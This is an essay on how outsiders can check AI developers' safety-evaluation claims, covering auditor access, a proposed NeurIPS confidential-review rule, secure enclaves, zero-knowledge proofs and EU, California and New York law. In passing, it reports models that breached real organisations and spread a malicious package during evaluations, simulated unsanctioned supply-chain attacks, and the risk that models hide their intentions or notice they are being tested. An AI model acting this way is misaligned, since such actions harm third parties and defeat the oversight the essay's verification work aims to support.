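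Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model tells conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear. An auditor with black-box access can only compare the model's answers, while white-box access also allows checking whether its internal state differs between the two kinds of user. Finding no difference would be stronger evidence that the model treats them alike, though methods for reading internal states are still imperfect.

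*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry less risk than sharing the model's internals, and show how the system will behave in practice. It treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit and leaves open when auditors need more.

Outside-the-box access is the most useful kind for checking a developer's published score. It includes the harness, prompts and scoring program, which would let a team rerun the test with ordinary queries to the right checkpoint. A team that had the weights but not these materials might attack the model better than the developer did, yet still be unable to tell how the developer got its score.

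Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to give auditors more access without leaks. Developers could run auditors' analyses on their own servers, so the weights never leave. They could host auditors in secure rooms, as nuclear facilities do for the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules could bind AI auditors as they bind financial auditors. Auditors may also be a smaller risk than employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

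### A proposed rule for safety claims

Vishwarupe and colleagues, four computer scientists at Oxford, want NeurIPS to add controlled review to its rules. Authors who claim in a NeurIPS paper that a frontier model is safe would have to publish the evidence, show it to a confidential panel, or make a weaker claim.

The rule would cover claims about highly capable general-purpose models if those claims are likely to influence regulation, standards or purchasing. A model counts as highly capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A smaller model also counts if the paper reports any test of whether it can help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks on its own, copy itself or deceive strategically. Authors therefore could not avoid the rule by training a small but dangerous model, or by reporting that they tested for a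 danger and found none.

The rule also requires a claim to go beyond a score. It does not cover a paper that reports "The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts" and draws no conclusion, but it does cover one that uses that figure to argue that the model is fit for release. It is unclear whether the rule covers a paper that reports a biological-weapons score without drawing a conclusion, because Vishwarupe and colleagues exempt purely descriptive numbers in one passage but include any paper that reports such a test in another.

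Authors would list every safety claim in a claim inventory, with the artefacts needed to evaluate it and the level of disclosure they want. They would also write a scope statement specifying which checkpoint they tested, whether they tested it offline or in live use, which parts of the system were switched on and what remained uncertain. Each claim would then go into one of three tiers.

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What they may claim |
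|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release would not materially raise the risk of harm | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or a substitute, the model version and instructions for a rerun | Whatever the evidence supports |
| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is feasible | The artefacts, to a panel or approved auditors; a summary and the reasons for redaction, to the public | Strong claims with stated qualifications |
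| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | The claim and the reasons for the restriction | Background only |

The most important rule in the proposal, in the last row, is that authors must narrow a claim if nobody outside can inspect the evidence. If the developer with the practice networks refused to show them even to the panel, it could still report that its model had failed to break in, but it could not conclude from this that the model was below its danger threshold or ready for release. NeurIPS would not accept an empirical safety paper whose main contribution depended on evidence that nobody outside could inspect.

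The panel for the controlled tier would have five to seven members serving three-year terms. Members would have to stand aside if they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years, or had received money from the authors' organisation in the past two. They would work in a secure environment that logged who opened what and was run by a government institute, an independent evaluator or a university laboratory. They would then publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence supports the claim. For material with no dangerous content, one reviewer could replace the panel.

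NeurIPS would introduce these changes over three years. In the first year, it would add five questions to the author checklist. Most authors could answer them in minutes because their papers make no such claim. In the second year, the panel would start with a pilot of at most five papers. In the third, accepted papers would carry a label similar to ACM's badges, and sanctions would begin. Authors who justified their tier poorly would have to revise. If they refused to move to the tier reviewers thought right, the conference would weaken the claim in its summary of the reviews and label the paper "Restricted Claim". Authors who asked for confidential review in bad faith would face desk rejection.

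Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that the pilot would take 40 to 60 hours per paper across the whole panel, or roughly 6 to 12 hours per member. That is enough time to read the prompts, question the threshold and recalculate scores from saved outputs, but very little for designing and running new tests. Evaluators often want at least 20 working days for an independent evaluation. The panel would therefore mostly check whether the evidence supports the claim, and seldom whether a better test would have contradicted it.

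### A biological-risk claim in the proposed system

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented paper on a model called Frontier-7B. The paper claims that, after training to refuse dangerous requests, the model stays below a threshold for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The evidence comes from a private set of 2,400 prompts. If "7B" means 7 billion parameters, the model is probably well below the computing threshold, but the paper is in scope because it reports a test of whether the model can help with weapons.

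The authors ask for the controlled tier. They state that they tested a launch candidate with its refusals relaxed, its other safeguards off and no tools for acting as an agent. The panel gets the prompts, the score for each one, the instructions to the AI judge, the reasoning behind the threshold and access to the checkpoint, and the public gets a summary.

The panel finds the claim adequately supported within its stated scope, with three caveats. The judge disagreed with the majority of human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, the test didn't cover agents, and nobody checked whether the model recognised that it was being tested. The first could be serious because, if the judge were wrong as often on the full set, about 190 of its 2,400 verdicts would be wrong, and a model close to the threshold might really be above it.

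The scope statement also reveals a problem that the imaginary panel misses. The authors credit refusal training with keeping the model below the threshold, but they tested the model with its refusals relaxed, so it is hard to see how the result could show the training's effect. The example is only an illustration, but it suggests that a public scope statement can help readers catch problems that a panel overlooks.

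Two other claims in the same paper are easier to handle. The first is that refusals on a public set of prompts rose from 71% to 94%, which anyone could check. The paper also reports that 90 days of monitoring suggested no increase in incidents. That evidence can't be shared even with the panel, so it appears only as background.

### Objections to the proposal

The most serious objection is that companies don't need NeurIPS, because they can publish safety claims on their own websites. They already do this with system cards, most of which never go to a conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies still submit their most significant technical work because peer review gives it a legitimacy that corporate publication can't. That may be true of research on new safety methods, but it doesn't lead companies to submit the documents that justify releases. The rule would therefore improve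 some of the research that system cards rely on but wouldn't apply to the cards themselves.

Companies might also stop submitting papers if the rules became stricter. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies already combine public reports, redactions and private disclosure, so they could fit this practice into the tiers or accept narrower claims. They argue that if a company can't show its evidence even in confidence, readers should take that into account. They are right about that, but if companies stopped submitting, readers would also lose the kind of detail that referees got from DeepSeek about R1. The first year of the plan requires only a few hours of paperwork, so it would be an easy way to find out how many companies leave.

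Two of the three tiers don't require dangerous material to be released, which is the reply to the objection that it can't be. But Vishwarupe and colleagues give live tests of whether a model can help with weapons of mass destruction as an example of evidence too sensitive for any outside review, while in their hypothetical paper, a weapons test goes to the panel. If companies could put most such tests in the restricted tier, the panel would rarely see the evidence that matters most.

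Reviewers might also leak secrets, or they might side with the companies they judge, since few people are qualified and many of them have worked with frontier developers. The proposed safeguards are recusal rules, fixed terms and access logs. The main text limits the panel to unaffiliated academics and staff of government institutes, but an appendix also admits staff of outside evaluators if no single developer supplies most of their organisation's funding. The appendix would also remove the authors' names from the material, though the panel could often guess the company from the checkpoint. These rules would reduce favouritism towards one company more than they would reduce general sympathy with the industry.

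A model may behave differently in use than in a test, even if reviewers check the test carefully. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this and say that the scope statement would at least make the uncertainty visible.

The proposal has no official standing. The 2026 NeurIPS rules described earlier include neither a claim inventory nor a confidential panel, and it is unclear whether the organisers will adopt the proposal.

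### Checking without a conference

Developers can have secret evidence checked in other ways, which differ in what they establish and how much they cost.

| Method | What it can establish | What readers must still trust | Cost | Use on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private version of a risk report | The redacted passages support the conclusion | The developer's data and scores | A few experts' reading time | Anthropic's policy provides for it |
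| Outside evaluators' own tests | Whether the finding holds on different tasks | That the evaluators had the right model and enough access | Days or weeks of specialist work | Yes, on several |
| Secure enclave | A stated program got this score from a stated model | The chip maker, and the quality of the test | Small in computing on suitable chips, larger in staff time | On a lighter commercial Gemini model |
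| Zero-knowledge proof | The same, by mathematics instead of special hardware | The quality of the test | Prohibitive for large models | None reported |

Reviewers who see a private report can judge whether the redactions hide a weak argument, but they can't confirm the numbers. For example, they would probably have missed Anthropic's mistake about how it had graded BenchCAD, because the written description of the grading was wrong.

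Evaluators who run their own tests don't depend on the developer's harness or scores. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* reports that the UK AI Security Institute published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview within a week and warned that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. In September 2026 the institute also reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations. These tests don't replicate the developer's own evaluations, so they can't confirm the developer's scores.

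Outside checks usually depend on the developer's consent. The AI Security Institute describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Researchers without an invitation may also face legal risks. Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog, reports that many speakers at an October 2024 workshop wanted legal protection for outside evaluators. One of them, Rumman Chowdhury, criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

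### Running a secret test on a secret model

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a temporary key that never leaves the hardware. The chip also has a secret signing key, derived from numbers the manufacturer burned into it. It uses this key to sign a hash of the enclave's software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.

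To run a test, the developer and the evaluator first agree on a program and check that the signed fingerprint matches it. The developer then sends the weights and the evaluator sends the prompts, both encrypted. The program runs the test and releases the agreed results, and the enclave shuts down. The fingerprint is only useful if people know which program it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore build the software so that anyone who compiles the public source code gets an identical copy.

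If either side also wants to hide parts of its own code, the enclave limits those parts to approved operations that can't send data out, such as adding arrays of numbers. The evaluator can then be confident that the developer's code won't copy the questions, even without reading all of it.

Anthropic, the UK institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried a secure enclave in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a run that used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset. The dataset was also public, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), so the trial protected no real secrets. The run took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and preparing and approving the computation took the rest.

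The first trial with actual confidential material took place in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that outside evaluators had tested a Google DeepMind model in an enclave. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluation institute AVERI used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that runs AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

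The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models, running on a machine with one specialised processor. Larger models need many processors working together, and the researchers behind the 2024 trial warned that the timing of messages between processors could leak information about the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published before the Gemini trial, said the method needed to become significantly more efficient before it would suit frontier models. Trask and colleagues now put the extra computing at less than 5%, but they cite an earlier source for this figure. The figure also excludes the time Google's legal, security and engineering staff spent on the project.

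Users of an enclave have to trust that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't collude against them. In the Gemini trial, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators couldn't treat the cloud provider as neutral. The secrecy of their prompts depended largely on the chip makers. Using a rival's cloud would separate the two roles, but Google would then have to send its weights there.

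An enclave can also help with the problem of checkpoints. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested a design in which the chip signs a record that ties the score to fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions. If the developer also serves the model from an enclave, customers can confirm that the version they are using is the one that received the score, which they cannot do with a system card.

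Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without one and $0.12 on a graphics processor, so the enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the usual hardware. (The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's introduction compares the run without an enclave to the graphics processor.) Most of the extra cost came from the slower processors, and the team expects the overhead to fall to about five times on graphics processors that support enclaves.

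The signed record contains a single overall score. If Singapore's institute had run its school mathematics test this way, the chip would have signed the incorrect score of 89.9%, and the institute's British and American partners would have had no transcripts to check for the error. An enclave can rule out an invented score or a swapped model, but someone still has to read the questions, the harness and a good sample of the answers. A confidential panel could do that, and using both methods would work better than using either alone.

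### Proof without special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) gives the example of a person who qualifies for a benefit by proving that they earn less than $30,000, without disclosing their exact income. The same method can show that a model with hidden weights produces particular answers to a given set of questions. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues used such proofs to prove the scores of several real models while keeping their weights private.

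Readers of such a proof don't have to trust a chip maker, but producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) considers the amount of computation prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. South and colleagues also used public test questions. Their method would protect a developer's weights, but an evaluator using it in that form would have to publish the test, and later models might then train on it.

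## What does the law require developers to record and show?

The main laws on frontier models in the European Union, California and New York require developers to assess their models' risks and report on the results. None of them requires developers to give outsiders what they would need to rerun a test. The European Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, but only for its own investigations. Legislators in California and New York passed bills that would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. California's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York has since replaced the text of its bill.

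A law can require developers to do any of five things: run tests, keep records of them, publish a summary, allow an audit, or make it possible to rerun the tests. It can impose any one of these duties without the others. For example, a developer can publish a summary after deleting the prompts, and an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedure without repeating any tests.

| Text | Status | Run tests | Keep records | Publish a summary | Admit an auditor | Enable a rerun |
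|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not of evaluations | The Commission or its experts, on request | No, though the Commission can request code |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary, published July 2025 | Yes | At least 10 years | If needed to assess or reduce risk | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Results must be reproducible, but nobody has to rerun them |
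| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Yes | While the model is available, plus five years | Safety protocol and audit report | Every year from 2026 | Records detailed enough to repeat the procedure |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Under the developer's own framework | Redacted passages only | Yes | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as signed | Signed December 2025, replaced March 2026 | Yes | While the model is deployed, plus five years | Safety protocol | Every year | Same as SB 1047 |
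| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Under the developer's own framework | Redacted passages, for five years | Yes | No | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | Pledge to monitor models | None reported | None reported | Pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | None reported |

### Reproducibility in the EU's Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. Their providers must evaluate them using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and must document attempts to make them misbehave. Annex XI requires the technical documentation to describe how the provider evaluated the model, including the criteria, measures and results. SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) lets the Commission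 request this documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. But a company can satisfy Annex XI with a description, which may leave out details another team would need to reproduce the evaluation.

The Code of Practice, which companies can use voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, available online from the Future of Life Institute, requires companies that sign it to make their main evaluations reproducible. The glossary defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results with the same data, code, computational techniques and test conditions, so that other people can validate them. This is close to the definition used here, and "consistent" allows small random differences between runs.

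But a signatory doesn't have to let anyone rerun its tests. The glossary lists several ways to show reproducibility, joined by "and/or". An independent team could reproduce the results, or the signatory could securely give enough of its evaluation data, code and documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Successful peer review also counts, although reviewers often don't run the code. So does the use of public APIs, standards and tools. A company might even argue that it had used a public tool such as Inspect, although its tasks and checkpoint were private. The AI Office would have grounds to reject that argument, because the Code is meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

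The Code also includes requirements meant to prevent errors that a rerun would repeat. Evaluations must be free of methodological faults that could undermine the results. The glossary's examples of good practice include keeping test questions out of the training data, inspecting outputs in detail and repeating tests under varied conditions. The leaky classifier would fail this standard even though its score is reproducible. Signatories must also elicit a model's capabilities as well as a relevant attacker could. If the developer with the practice networks stopped each attempt after an hour, but real attackers would let the model run for a day, the evaluation would not meet this requirement even if its score were reproducible.

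Signatories report all this to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the time they release the model. They must describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and provide at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random samples are better evidence than excerpts the company picks, but five is a small number. If a harness fault spoiled one attempt in 20, five random attempts would include a spoiled one only about 23% of the time. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

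Under the Code, the AI Office gets the full report, including trade secrets, with redactions only where national security law requires them. Signatories publish a summary only if it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

Outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is no riskier than an earlier model the company has already assessed as acceptable, or the company searched early and still couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate length for most evaluations, but doesn't set a fixed minimum. SecureBio had only four days with GPT-6 Astra. Longer tests take up more of developers' staff time and can delay a release, so companies have a commercial reason to keep them short.

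These commitments apply only to companies that sign. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, while Meta refused. Meta still has to comply with Article 55 if it offers such a model in the EU, but it can show compliance in another way.

The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the Act's computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations might soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to narrow the scope to the most advanced ones. Their concern is reasonable, because a company with a less capable model would face the same paperwork for a smaller risk. However, the Code allows simpler compliance for small companies and less detail where the risk is lower.

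### The Commission's access to source code

The Commission's power to run its own evaluations of models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. Under the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission can use this power to check whether a company is complying, if the documents it has obtained are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through APIs or other technical means, "including source code".

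Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission first issues a decision that specifies the access it wants and a deadline. It can ask for the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The company must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. This is much more than the black-box access that outside testers have usually had.

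The Act is less clear on whether the Commission could demand the harness and scoring program behind a published score. Article 92 gives access to the *model*, and a company might argue that its evaluation software is a separate product. The Commission could reply that employees can use that software, or it could request the software under Article 91 as information it needs to check compliance. The Commission seems to have the stronger case, since it can hardly judge whether an evaluation met the Act's standards without seeing how the company scored it.

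The regulation includes several protections for trade secrets. Experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain suitable security. Before appointing them, the Commission must consider their ties to AI companies, including any contracts in the previous 12 months. The company under evaluation can object that an expert isn't independent or qualified. If the Commission later proposes a fine, the company can use the case file to defend itself, but normally only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts see the unredacted documents. This arrangement resembles the confidential panel that Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed for NeurIPS, except that a company can't avoid it by publishing elsewhere.

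The Commission can keep its own tests secret too. It may require a developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which would leave the developer with no record of their questions to train on.

A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while journals and conferences have no comparable sanction. In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, after a preliminary finding that the company has broken the law.

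However, the power is for investigations, and the regulation doesn't provide for routine checks of every model. It also doesn't require the Commission to publish what it finds, so customers may never learn whether it confirmed a system card's scores. Staffing could also limit the Commission's investigations. The experts behind the Code's safety chapter praised the AI Office's staff but said there were too few of them, and recommended 100 people for its safety unit and 200 for the whole team implementing the Act. The powers are only about two months old, so it is too early to judge how much access the Commission will seek.

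### The replication clause in California

In August 2024, California's legislature passed a more direct requirement in SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train, along with some models built on them. Before releasing such a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer would also have had to record the tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure".

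The clause required developers to make these records only "as and when reasonably possible". They then had to keep them for as long as the model was available, plus five years.

The bill's wording didn't make clear how much a developer would have had to save. It referred to the testing *procedure*, so it didn't clearly require the developer to keep the original code or checkpoint. A detailed written description might have been enough for someone to replicate the test with new software. But a strict regulator could have argued that only the code is detailed enough, since scores depend so much on the harness. The bill gave no test for deciding between these readings.

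The clause also didn't say who could see the records. It only required developers to record and keep the information, although the blogger thezvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that "we" would get to examine and replicate the safety test results. The bill separately required developers to publish a redacted safety protocol, which had to identify a testing procedure. California's attorney general could request the full protocol and the full report of an annual outside audit.

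That audit was the most likely check on the records. Auditors would have had access to unredacted material where they needed it, and would have assessed compliance with the whole section, including the replication clause. They could have reported that a developer's records weren't detailed enough, but they wouldn't have had to repeat any tests themselves. The bill reserved its largest fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If inadequate records were the only violation, a court would more likely have ordered the developer to improve them.

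Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objections were that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted regulation to rest on evidence about how AI systems were developing. These were objections to the bill as a whole, so the veto is weak evidence of whether he would have accepted a narrower law on test records.

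When the legislature returned to the subject, a California State Assembly committee analysis quoted a warning that early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. This dilemma is a good reason not to fix a detailed testing method in law, since the method may soon be out of date, but it is a weaker reason not to require records. Keeping them wastes some storage and staff time if the risks turn out to be small. But if the risks are large, investigators will want to know exactly what the developer tested, and nobody can recreate those records years later.

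### How New York removed the clause

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which contained almost the same clause. According to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*, the bill would have required developers to record their tests and results, when reasonably possible, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. Developers would have had to keep the records while the model was deployed and for five years afterwards.

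Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025. According to the National Law Review, the statute as signed still contained the replication clause and required annual independent audits. But she signed it under an agreement to amend it, and legislators introduced the amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, in January 2026. The bill repeals the original text and replaces it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the final amendment to 27 March 2026 and says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

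The clause may have been in force briefly. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the original act as entering into force on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. If that date is right, then for about eight days New York developers had to keep test records detailed enough for replication.

The new text doesn't include a similar duty among its rules on transparency and reporting. The nearest equivalent is that a developer who redacts a published document must keep the redacted information for five years. Under this rule, a developer has to keep the full prompts only if it wrote them into its system card and then redacted them.

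Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry against the stronger rules the sponsors wanted. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that the amended law closely follows California's SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) adds that legislators kept several important provisions of their own. The replication clause wasn't one of them. The most likely explanation is that New York copied SB 53, which had no such clause, and not that anyone had shown the clause to be unworkable.

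Companies have a reasonable interest in consistent rules, since separate paperwork for each state costs money. But a developer could have met the New York requirement without breaking any California rule, and could have used the same files for both. Protecting trade secrets is a poor reason for removing the clause, because it didn't require developers to publish anything. Companies may have worried that opponents in a lawsuit would demand the records. Such demands are a real burden, but they are also one way to expose a misleading safety claim.

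### What California and New York require instead

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks and protects unreleased weights. New York's amended act has much the same requirement. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

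When one of these companies releases a new frontier model, the New York law requires it to publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The company can publish these summaries in a system card. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the state, the company must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

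A summary can be very short. The developer with the practice networks could report only that its model passed 20% of the tasks, which was below its danger threshold, and that no outsiders took part. The law doesn't expressly require it to report the number of runs, the time limit or most of the other details in the STREAM standard. The developer can also redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

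New York also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so the developer would probably avoid a penalty if the 20% was an honest mistake caused by a weak harness. The ban would cover an invented score, but it could be hard to prove that the score was invented, since the developer doesn't have to keep the logs that could be used to show this.

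The law requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company that promised in its framework to save its evaluation code and outputs would therefore break the law by deleting them, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

### Outside audits and voluntary rules

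In its report on the White House accord, NPR found that no law yet required outside evaluation of AI models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that legal mandates were necessary because the companies "have all the bargaining power". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's public release. A legal minimum for this period would prevent a developer from choosing the evaluator that asks for the least time.

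Several state bills would give outsiders a larger role. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, although an audit of a company's compliance need not include new tests of its model. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. Certification could fund more thorough checks, but a certifier that depends on developers for its income might be reluctant to fail them. California's AB 1405, introduced the same year, proposed a state register of auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct.

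US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal testing programme and provide code, training data and weights on request. That would give an American regulator access similar to the Commission's, but as a condition of releasing a model and not only during an investigation.

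The strongest objection to compulsory evaluation is that the science isn't ready. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. If she is right, a law that prescribed particular tests could force companies to spend money on poor ones and treat a pass as proof of safety. The objection applies much less to a duty to save the code and outputs, because researchers need them to find out which tests are poor.

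Voluntary guidance is easier to revise than a statute. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, has issued guidance on benchmark evaluations, but companies are free to ignore it. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider guidance from NIST and other standards bodies. A law could similarly require good records and leave the technical details to an agency that can update them.

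The accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceXAI pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. They could keep that promise even if the auditor only reviewed policies and interviewed staff, and never saw the code behind any evaluation score.

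Much also depends on what "independent" means. Shortly before the accord, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. NPR pointed out that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools. The EU's rules would require the Commission to consider that relationship before appointing Accenture to evaluate an Anthropic model.

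## Could a requirement cover developers' internal research code?

Regulators could require frontier developers to preserve their research code, have a second team check it and show it to inspectors, without requiring them to publish it. Banks and drug-testing laboratories already follow similar rules. The main AI laws don't require all of this, though the European Commission can demand a model's source code during an investigation.

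Internal research code is the unpublished software a company uses to train, test, monitor and run experiments on its models. It includes training environments (simulated tasks in which a model receives rewards) and the harnesses used in safety evaluations. It also includes monitors, which are programs (often language models themselves) that check other models for misbehaviour, and the short scripts that turn raw results into the numbers in a system card.

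A bug in any of these can make a published conclusion false. Suppose the developer with the practice networks reports that its model passed 40 of 200 tasks, or 20%, below its danger threshold of 22%. In ten of the failed tasks, the harness ran out of memory just before the model would have succeeded. The correct score is 25%, above the threshold. The system card describes the harness as its builders understood it, so even a careful reader would have no reason to suspect a fault.

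### Errors that developers reported

Outsiders mostly learn of such errors from the companies themselves, as with Anthropic's correction of its BenchCAD scores. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. One model's malicious package on PyPI, a public software library, ran on 15 systems. The evaluations dated back to April, so the public heard about the first of them at least three months later.

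Anthropic disclosed in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had let the program that assigns rewards see the model's private reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Developers read this reasoning to look for bad intentions, and they try not to reward or penalise it, in case the model learns to hide those intentions. The error therefore weakens any claim that the model's reasoning reveals what it intends, and outsiders could hardly have discovered the error by testing the finished model.

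Errors can also arise after testing. In September 2025, Anthropic published a post-mortem on three bugs in the software that runs its models for customers. In its worst hour, one bug sent 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different version. Anthropic said its evaluations had not captured the decline in quality that users reported.

These examples all come from Anthropic, which may be because it discloses more of its mistakes than its competitors do. They don't show that it makes more mistakes. Nobody outside the companies knows how many errors remain undisclosed or undiscovered.

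AI systems now write much of this code. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May. The figure is self-reported and doesn't show whether the code has more mistakes than code written by people. A reviewer can ask a colleague why a harness stops after an hour, but the reasons behind an AI agent's choice may be lost unless the company saves the session. Ordinary engineering discipline would also help. At a 2024 workshop covered by Freedom to Tinker, Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University said that secure development practices would have prevented about half the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems.

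### A minimum record for one result

A company could keep a standard record for each result that supports a release decision or a published safety claim. For the 20% score, the record might contain the following.

| Item | What it would catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the harness, prompts and scoring code | A report that describes different code from the code that ran | Almost none, since version-control software tracks this already |
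| Environment: the practice networks, other software, and memory and time limits | Failures caused by crashes or by software that later changed | Storage and some setup |
| Checkpoint | A score from a different model than the one released | Protecting the weights from theft |
| Configuration: tools, temperature, safeguards and attempts per task | Weak elicitation, or a best-of-many score reported as a single attempt | A few minutes if the harness saves it automatically |
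| Seeds | A score that depends on a lucky draw | Almost none |
| Full logs of every run, including abandoned ones | Selective reporting, cheating by the model and harness faults | Staff time to read them |
| Retention for the life of the model plus five years | Errors that come to light after release | Keeping old models secure for years |
| Rerun by a second team | Missing records, arithmetic mistakes and undocumented manual steps | Computing for another run and several days of staff time |

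Storage is a minor expense. If the model made five attempts at each task and each attempt produced five million tokens, the logs would take up about 20 gigabytes. A trillion-parameter checkpoint, stored at two bytes per parameter, would take up two terabytes. Both would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Seeds also take up little space, but they are the least useful item because commercial servers can give different answers even with the same seed.

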